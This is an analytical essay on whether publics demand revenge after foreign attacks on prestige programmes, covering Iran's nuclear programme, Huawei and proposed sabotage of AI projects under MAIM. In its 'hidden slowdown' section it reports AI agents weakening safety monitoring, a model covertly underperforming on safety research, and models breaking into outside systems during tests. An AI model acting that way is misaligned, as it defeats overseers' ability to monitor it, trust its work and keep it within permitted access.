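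On 27 November 2020, assassins near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iranian leaders blamed Israel, which did not claim the killing. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* published a call to attack the Israeli port of Haifa. In a law passed within days, parliament required uranium enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to restrict international inspections. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law and promised to respond to the killing at the proper time.

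About two months later, researchers asked Iranians how their country should respond to evidence of foreign involvement in the death of an important citizen or official. In CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion, At the Start of the Biden Administration* (2021), 61 per cent chose revenge and 36 per cent preferred diplomatic and legal action. The question referred to more than one such killing in the past year. Many people were probably also thinking of General Qassem Soleimani, whom the United States had openly killed in January 2020, so the 61 per cent does not measure anger about Fakhrizadeh alone.

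Support for punishing military incidents in general fell slightly, from 77 per cent in 2019 to 72 per cent. If the killing made Iranians more aggressive, the effect was too small or too brief to show up in answers to this question.

The same survey contains better evidence that honour mattered. About 85 per cent said it would be meaningful if the United States condemned the killing as a violation of international law, even though a condemnation would have brought Iran no money or centrifuges. By September 2021 the figure for condemning the assassinations of Iranian scientists had fallen to 76 per cent, the same as for a full American return to the 2015 nuclear deal. Dafoe and colleagues similarly argue that apologies reduce the pressure to retaliate by letting the target save face.

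Iran did not openly strike Israel, although most people in the poll favoured revenge. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021. A faster programme could have satisfied part of the public's demand for a response, like the cyber reply in the earlier model. With the same invented values and no added risk of escalation, the leader can hold back if the faster programme satisfies at least 37.5 per cent of the demand. But Iran's leaders also had a reason for restraint unrelated to public pressure. Joe Biden was about to take office, and they hoped for relief from sanctions.

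### The open strikes since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel within a day of the first attack and later at an American base in Qatar. Iran had shown restraint after covert attacks, which fits the domestic explanation. But the 2025 strikes were also far larger and killed hundreds of people, so Iran would have had strong reasons to retaliate even without the attacks on its nuclear sites.

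Two polls of Iranian opinion taken about three months after the Twelve-Day War had very different results. Gallagher and colleagues interviewed people by telephone. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a foundation based in the Netherlands, ran an online survey for *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025).

| | Gallagher and colleagues | GAMAAN |
|---|---|---|
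| Respondents | 1,000, reached through landlines | 30,372, reached through a VPN network |
| Nuclear weapons | 51% want bombs as well as nuclear power | 36% want Iran to build them, 49% do not |
| Future of the programme | 56% would expand it, 28% would rebuild it | 47% would stop enrichment to prevent another war, 36% disagree |
| Performance in the war | 90% say the missile attacks on Israel succeeded | 58% say the state failed to protect the people |

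People who answer a landline may worry that the authorities are listening. In the telephone poll, 22 per cent said that Iranians are generally afraid to voice political opinions. Of these respondents, only 6 per cent trusted the authorities, but 60 per cent wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear programme. Fear of the government therefore probably doesn't explain most of the support for rebuilding.

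GAMAAN promises more anonymity, but it recruits volunteers from among people who use software to get around censorship. Opponents of the government are probably more likely to use such software and to volunteer. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it may not fully correct for political views. The true figures may lie somewhere between those of the two polls.

The telephone surveys also found little change in opinion from before the war to after it. In October 2024, 80 per cent said that Iran should rebuild or expand its programme if the United States attacked it, and 84 per cent said so after the attack. Support for nuclear weapons rose from 47 to 51 per cent over the same period. The share calling the programme "very important" was 74 per cent in March 2024 and 73 per cent after the war. With samples of about 1,000, sampling error alone could produce differences this small. Most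 of the growth in support for the bomb had come earlier, during the Gaza war and the first open exchanges of fire between Israel and Iran. A general sense of danger therefore seems to have influenced opinion more than damage to the programme did.

GAMAAN's question about what had upset people during the war comes closest to isolating pride in the programme. Civilian casualties deeply upset 73 per cent, attacks on Iranian territory 46 per cent, the killing of nuclear scientists 30 per cent and the destruction of nuclear facilities only 22 per cent. More people reported anger at the Islamic Republic (42 per cent) than at Israel (30 per cent). Even if the sample contains too many opponents of the government, the 51-point gap between civilian casualties and the destruction of nuclear facilities is large.

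Even so, Iranians appear to disapprove of inaction. In the telephone poll, 55 per cent thought Iran had been wrong not to respond immediately when Israel struck its air defences in October 2024, and 79 per cent wanted to punish violations of Iranian waters or airspace and attacks on Iranian ships or aircraft. Neither question concerned the nuclear programme, so these answers suggest that m is large but do not show that h is.

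Opinion became more hostile to the government in 2026. In January the authorities killed large numbers of protesters. The United States and Israel then fought a 39-day war against Iran in which they killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire paused the fighting in April, and Washington and Tehran signed an agreement in June.

Maleki (2026), in *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, reports that in GAMAAN's next survey, taken late that month, 60 per cent had been pleased to see the Islamic Republic weakened, and support for building nuclear weapons had fallen to 27 per cent. People were evenly split on whether the war was an act of aggression against Iran, with about 42 per cent on each side. This survey also relied on VPN users. Its 31,450 responses were so unbalanced that, after weighting, they were about as informative as 6,211 from a balanced sample.

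In the same survey, 94 per cent agreed with the slogan "Long live Iran". Iranians can evidently love their country without seeing an attack on the state's military power as an attack on themselves. In the 2025 survey, 63 per cent had already said the Twelve-Day War was between Israel and the Islamic Republic, not the Iranian people.

The government meanwhile kept promising revenge. Iran International (2026), an opposition outlet, observes that much of this rhetoric since Soleimani's death has consisted of billboards, murals, funeral displays and threats. Iran has also acted on some of its vows by firing missiles at American bases and at Israel. But the displays may help leaders satisfy loyal supporters without starting another war.

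### Huawei and the appeal of self-reliance

Chinese reactions to American restrictions on Huawei show that people can see a foreign government's action as deliberate and hostile without wanting a violent response. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to the company, China's best-known maker of phones and network equipment. In 2020 it cut off the company's supply of chips made in foreign factories with American tools. The restrictions badly damaged Huawei's phone business abroad.

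Many Chinese consumers responded by buying Huawei phones, and the government made technological self-reliance a central goal of its five-year plan for 2021–25. Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Social media users celebrated with mock advertisements that presented Raimondo as the phone's brand ambassador.

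China retaliated commercially in 2023 by restricting some purchases from the American chipmaker Micron and controlling exports of two metals used in chipmaking. But there was no comparable public campaign for military action. Sales figures and social media posts are weaker evidence than polls, particularly because state media encouraged the enthusiasm and censors could remove other views.

In surveys in China, Dafoe and colleagues found disapproval of leaders who denounce a provocation but do not act tough. Self-reliance may also spare Chinese leaders this disapproval, because a government that spends heavily on chip factories can denounce the United States and point to a tough response that carries little risk of war.

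### When people want something other than revenge

These cases suggest which conditions favour each reaction, but they come from only a few countries. More than one reaction can also occur at once.

| Reaction | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Revenge | The attack is open and deliberate, people die, and citizens identify with the programme |
| More money for the programme | The setback casts doubt on the country's technical ability, and engineers can plausibly catch up or rebuild |
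| Blame of the government | Citizens already distrust their leaders, or the attack exposes an obvious failure of security |
| Indifference | The damage is invisible, or people have more urgent worries and see the programme as the government's rather than their own |

If voters will punish a leader for poor security whether or not the leader retaliates, their blame gives the leader no reason to strike. But a leader may hope that a strike will distract voters from the security failure. For the leader who faces an m of 3 and an h of 0, doing nothing costs 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. If retaliation would also remove blame worth 1, the cost of doing nothing rises to 5.4, which is more than c, and the leader retaliates.

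A setback can embarrass a government even when it conceals the cause. After the Natanz explosion in July 2020, Iranian officials first spoke of an incident and said they would withhold the cause for security reasons. In August they called it sabotage. A government that describes sabotage as an accident avoids demands for revenge but makes its engineers look incompetent. If it admits the sabotage, citizens can ask why the security services failed to prevent it. The more a government has boasted about a programme, the more embarrassing either explanation is likely to be.

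## What an attack on a prestige AI project would set off at home

Some strategists want states to threaten attacks on AI projects, so governments may have to decide whether to avenge one. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that helped to prevent nuclear war.

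### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, so rivals would try to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in the training of AI models, and could go as far as physical strikes on data centres. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to race ahead.

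Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers would clearly justify sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that some cyberattacks would leave few signs and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", partly because training results vary naturally, so a disappointing model need not look sabotaged. But a threat deters only if the rival knows about it. The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States must make clear that it would retaliate against a destabilising AI project.

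A public threat makes a later denial harder to believe, as Putin's warning may have done in the experiment about Poland. If an American president had promised to stop a Chinese superintelligence project and a Chinese data centre then failed, the United States would be the obvious suspect. Governments could partly avoid this by threatening each other in private, and Hendrycks and Khoja favour continuing talks between states. They also suggest that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. To keep domestic pressure low, the rival's leaders would have to receive that message without their citizens learning of it.

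### What the debate assumes about voters

Writers on MAIM have discussed what leaders would fear much more than what their citizens would demand. Hendrycks and Khoja do mention domestic opinion, but in the attacking country, where they expect governments to have little difficulty justifying sabotage once people understand the danger of superintelligence. If they are right, attackers would have one less reason to act in secret, and more of them might claim their attacks. The target's leaders would then face more pressure to respond.

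Hendrycks and Khoja also write that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or retaliation, because sabotage delays a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. They are right about the delay, but whether the sabotage leads to a war depends heavily on how the target responds.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal in 2025. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and constant mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In this account, the danger comes from frightened leaders who misread each other, and voters hardly appear.

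Mazarr would prefer that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. A project that can survive an attack should be a less attractive target, and its leaders could more easily tell voters that the attack had failed.

Wildeford and Delaney give voters more attention in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that if an American president negotiated under threat of sabotage, opponents could portray the president as weak, which might prevent a sensible settlement, while anti-war feeling could push the president into an unwise one. They also describe an alternative policy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. A president who made that promise and then ignored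 a known attack would be penalized at home both for inaction and for breaking the promise (an audience cost).

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
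- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The third rests partly on Delaney's judgement that Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that their government will be accountable enough to negotiate. But Delaney also says that hawks could win if yielding looked weak, and that public opinion may not determine foreign policy in the short term.

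Both sides of this debate therefore leave out how many citizens would know about an attack, though that number matters to the domestic explanation. An American president could yield to sabotage much more easily if voters had never heard of it. Delaney comes close to this point in suggesting that the United States might present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns.

### How much Americans care about leading in AI

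There appears to be no published poll on how Americans or Chinese people would react to an attack on their country's leading AI project. Polls on related questions suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI but that many dislike what the industry is building.

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent gave it at least a 6 and 37 per cent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view that the United States must win the AI race.

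That conclusion looks too strong given Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Only 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, while 34 per cent called it somewhat important and 22 per cent not too important or not important at all. The two surveys are compatible, since a rating of 6 or 7 out of 10 probably means something like "somewhat important". People who feel this way might be sorry to see a laboratory sabotaged but not want to fight over it.

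The figure was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats. It was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30. A Republican president would hear the strongest calls for a response from the party's own supporters, whose backing the president most needs to keep but who may also be the easiest to persuade.

Americans also disagree about whether they have a lead to defend. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent thought they were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. But *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a poll by the British firm Public First in which just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI power. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. The gap also suggests that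 many people have no firm opinion, which would be unusual if AI were a source of deep national pride.

When China's DeepSeek released a powerful chatbot in January 2025, Americans made it the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores. Many of them responded to China's success as customers, though this doesn't show that they were indifferent to it.

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI. In Public First's polls, the share expecting it to make society better fell from 39 per cent in 2024 to 31 per cent in 2026, while the share expecting it to make society worse rose from 34 to 40 per cent. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result.

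Data centres are a particular source of resentment. In the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Much of the hostility is about who pays. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to compete with China. A reply that accepted more building but demanded protection for consumers beat that argument by a net 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by only 4.

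A foreign government could try to exploit this resentment. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that an adversary might use information operations to amplify discontent with data centres and the power and water projects that supply them. But people can resent a data centre and still object when a foreign power destroys it. The polls suggest that pride would add little to an American demand for revenge, but they don't measure how much anger the attack itself would cause.

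### Pride in Chinese AI

The Chinese evidence is more limited but suggests more pride. *Which AI do you trust?*, in Melbourne Asia Review, draws on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, as DeepSeek became famous. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese AI tools, and their reasons were rarely technical. A teacher compared using a Chinese chatbot to supporting "our own team" and said, "I feel proud that we have our own AI".

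Some of the same people distrusted Chinese AI. A graduate student used ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government would not find out, and a lawyer thought domestic chatbots avoided discussing the government's real faults. Twenty city dwellers cannot represent China, but the interviews show that people can be proud of national AI and still be suspicious of the state behind it.

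DeepSeek also became a public symbol. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, reports that an annual review of the Chinese language chose the company's name as domestic word of the year for 2025. It also reports that people in the industry think others still underestimate DeepSeek's effect on the nation's fortunes. Chinese media operate under state control, so these reports are better evidence of what the authorities want to celebrate than of what the public feels.

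Polls provide some indirect support. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports that 87 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* uses parallel surveys to compare how much the two publics care about their countries' standing. People can trust a technology without taking pride in it, and respondents in China may give the answers they think the authorities want. Still, a Chinese public that likes AI and values leadership has more reason than the American public to feel humiliated by an attack on a leading laboratory.

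The Chinese public would also be quick to suspect the United States. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said the United States was not a friend. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026), another survey found support for a hard line if a new trade war broke out. The researchers said that Chinese people see their country as one of two leading powers and expect the United States to treat it as one. But people who support tariffs in a trade war may not support missile strikes.

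### Iranian attacks on American data centres

Iran has openly attacked American data centres, but these attacks reveal little about public pressure. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (MSN, 2026) reports that Iran launched drones at data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began bombing the country. More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline.

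In July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had attacked what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026). American forces struck Iran at about the same time, but *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reports that the United States said its strikes were meant to protect merchant ships. If the American government had felt strong pressure to avenge the data centre, it would have had an obvious reason to mention the attack.

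No one appears to have published a poll of Americans, Emiratis or Bahrainis about these attacks. The clearest reactions were commercial. Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions, and OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates were considering underground sites. The Emirates had spent years persuading Washington to sell them advanced AI chips, so some of their government's prestige depended on the industry. The government seems to have responded by looking for ways to protect the industry.

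The United States was already at war with Iran when the data centres were attacked, so nobody can tell whether those attacks alone would have led it to retaliate. The sites were also commercial facilities on foreign soil. An attack in peacetime on a famous laboratory in California or Hangzhou would be much more provocative.

### Estimates for three attacks

The earlier model, with insiders included, can help to compare three kinds of attack. A leader retaliates with armed force if

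g + qK + rE > c

Here g is the leader's own gain from retaliating, qK is pressure from the public, rE is pressure from informed insiders, and c is the expected harm from escalation. The most important unknown is g, because nobody outside a government knows how much its leaders would want to hit back. The table therefore shows c − qK − rE, the level g would have to reach before the leader chose armed retaliation.

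All the values are judgements, not measurements. Here c is 10, twice its earlier value, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The figure in brackets is the part of K that comes from pride in the project.

| Attack | Target | q | K (pride) | qK | rE | g must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden slowdown | United States | 0 | 2 (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Hidden slowdown | China | 0 | 3 (1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
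| Publicly attributed cyberattack | United States | 0.6 | 2 (0.5) | 1.2 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Publicly attributed cyberattack | China | 0.3 | 3 (1.5) | 0.9 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Strike that kills staff | United States | 0.9 | 6 (0.5) | 5.4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Strike that kills staff | China | 0.7 | 7 (1.5) | 4.9 | 1 | 4.1 |

Deaths raise K by 4 because they strongly increased support for retaliation in most of the experiments. Pride adds the most pressure after a deadly strike on China, but even then only about 1 point. Insiders matter more in the United States because legislators there can oppose the president openly and because, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) observes, countering China in AI is a rare point of agreement between the parties. In China, Xi Jinping has removed many of the generals who might have pressed for a response.

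### A hidden slowdown

In the first case, a rival secretly interferes with an AI project so that its next model arrives late or performs badly. The public sees a disappointing product and puts no pressure on anyone to retaliate.

The leaders may not know about the sabotage either. Training can go wrong for many innocent reasons, and a company's engineers might spend months looking for a mistake of their own making. If the government holds back because it never detected an attack, relief from public pressure does not explain its restraint. That explanation applies only if intelligence officers discover the sabotage and the leaders then keep it quiet.

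AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have made an accident easier to believe. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published that November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without revealing it. A company whose model suddenly performed badly would have good reason to suspect the model before suspecting a foreign spy.

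In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Such incidents give a plausible story to a target's government that wants to hide an attack, and to an attacker that wants to deny that it acted deliberately. An American government accused of sabotaging a Chinese laboratory could say that a company's agent had escaped from a test. Many Chinese people might not believe it, just as many did not believe that the United States had bombed their embassy in Belgrade by mistake. But Chinese leaders who wanted to avoid a fight could accept the explanation and ask for an apology.

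The opposite danger is that an agent might really damage a foreign AI project by accident, and the foreign government might take it for the first step in a campaign of sabotage. Public threats of the kind MAIM requires would make this mistake more likely.

Secrecy would probably be harder to keep in the United States than in China. Delaney notes that independent private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so a president would need engineers and executives, as well as officials, to stay silent. The Chinese government has more power over its companies and can censor what their employees write. But if the secret held, an American president could give in unusually easily by slowing the project down and calling it a safety measure, because most voters say they prefer stricter rules to a lead over China.

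### A cyberattack with a named culprit

In the second case, malicious software disables a major AI project for several weeks without hurting anyone. Investigators publicly blame the rival government, which denies responsibility.

If the United States were the target, politicians might be more eager to retaliate than voters, as they were after the SolarWinds hack. Destroying equipment is more provocative than stealing data, so the estimate allows for some pressure to use force. Suspicion of China could also lead people to demand less proof, as they did in the experiment on certainty. Even if K were 4 instead of 2, g would still have to exceed 5.6 for the president to choose armed retaliation.

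In this case, publicity lowers the American threshold for g by 2.7 points compared with the hidden slowdown. Legislators and other insiders account for 1.5 of those points, and the public for 1.2. Even if an attack angered few voters, Congress could still treat it as a test of the president's toughness. A president could probably pass that test with sanctions or a cyberattack on the rival's own AI project, since Americans tend to favour responses in kind.

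The Chinese government could censor the news or describe the failure as a technical fault. Many users would notice if a popular chatbot stopped working, but the outage alone wouldn't show them the cause. The estimate assumes that only 30 per cent of the public would learn of the attack and blame the United States. An American denial would do little to calm those who heard the accusation, because so many already regard the United States as hostile.

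Beijing might also choose to publicise the attack. If q then rose to 0.8, public pressure would increase from 0.9 to 2.4, and g would have to exceed only 6.6. Beijing would probably want public support either for retaliation or for more spending on Chinese AI. The response to American restrictions on Huawei suggests that more spending is a realistic alternative to force.

### A strike that kills staff

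A strike that killed employees would create by far the most pressure. People who had never cared who led in AI, or who had campaigned against the data centre, could still want revenge for the dead.

In the American estimate, the president would retaliate if g, the strength of the president's own wish to deter further attacks, exceeded 2.6, so a fairly modest wish would be enough. This result depends heavily on c, the expected harm from escalation. If c were 14, g would have to exceed 6.6, and the president might hold back even after many deaths, as Ronald Reagan did after the Beirut bombing. If c were 5, pressure from the public and insiders would lead to retaliation even if the president had no wish to deter further attacks.

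A Chinese missile strike might leave no time for public pressure to matter. Delaney points out that the United States apparently could not tell whether a Chinese long-range missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American leaders might have to decide how to respond while the missile was in flight, before the public knew about it, so public opinion would influence only what they did afterwards.

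If the strike hit China, censors would struggle to hide the explosion and the deaths. They might still persuade some people that it was an industrial accident, especially if saboteurs caused the explosion and nobody saw a missile. China did not use force after the Belgrade bombing, but its public now expects the United States to treat China as an equal, and its leaders have many more ways to retaliate.

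Secrecy would have its greatest effect in this case. If all but a few insiders believed that a deadly explosion at an American laboratory was an accident, the value that g must exceed would rise from 2.6 to 9.5. But a government would also find this attack the hardest to pass off as an accident, and voters would be furious if they later learned that their leaders had lied about the deaths.

Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. The experiments on lethal attacks support this advice. Remote sites would help less if attackers targeted the researchers, who mostly work in cities.

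### Leaders who fear losing the race

Secrecy cannot restrain leaders who want to retaliate for their own reasons, and AI may give them strong ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. A leader who believed this would consider even a few months' delay a disaster. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post quoted President Trump as saying that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period".

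A leader with a g of 10 would retaliate in every row of the table, including the two in which the public knows nothing, while a leader with a g of 2 would retaliate in none. Whether the public learns of the attack changes the decision only for leaders in between. For the American cyberattack, that means a g above 6.8 and at most 9.5.

It is hard to say where real leaders stand. Mazarr argues neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive victory. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, g may be moderate for now, but it could rise quickly if one side came to believe the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

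Leaders with a high g might not choose armed force, because they could sabotage the rival's project in return. Suppose, again as a judgement, that an American president with a g of 8 learns of a hidden slowdown. The president would lose 8.5 by doing nothing, including the pressure from insiders, and 10 by retaliating with armed force. Secret sabotage might achieve three-quarters of what the president wants and satisfy the insiders, with an escalation risk of 3. The total loss would then be 0.25 × 8 + 3, or 5, making sabotage the best of the three choices.

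The public would not see the retaliation, but the rival would then face the same choice about its own damaged project. If each secret attack in such an exchange had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one of ten attacks became public would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Voters might then learn about the whole series at once, including their own government's part in it.
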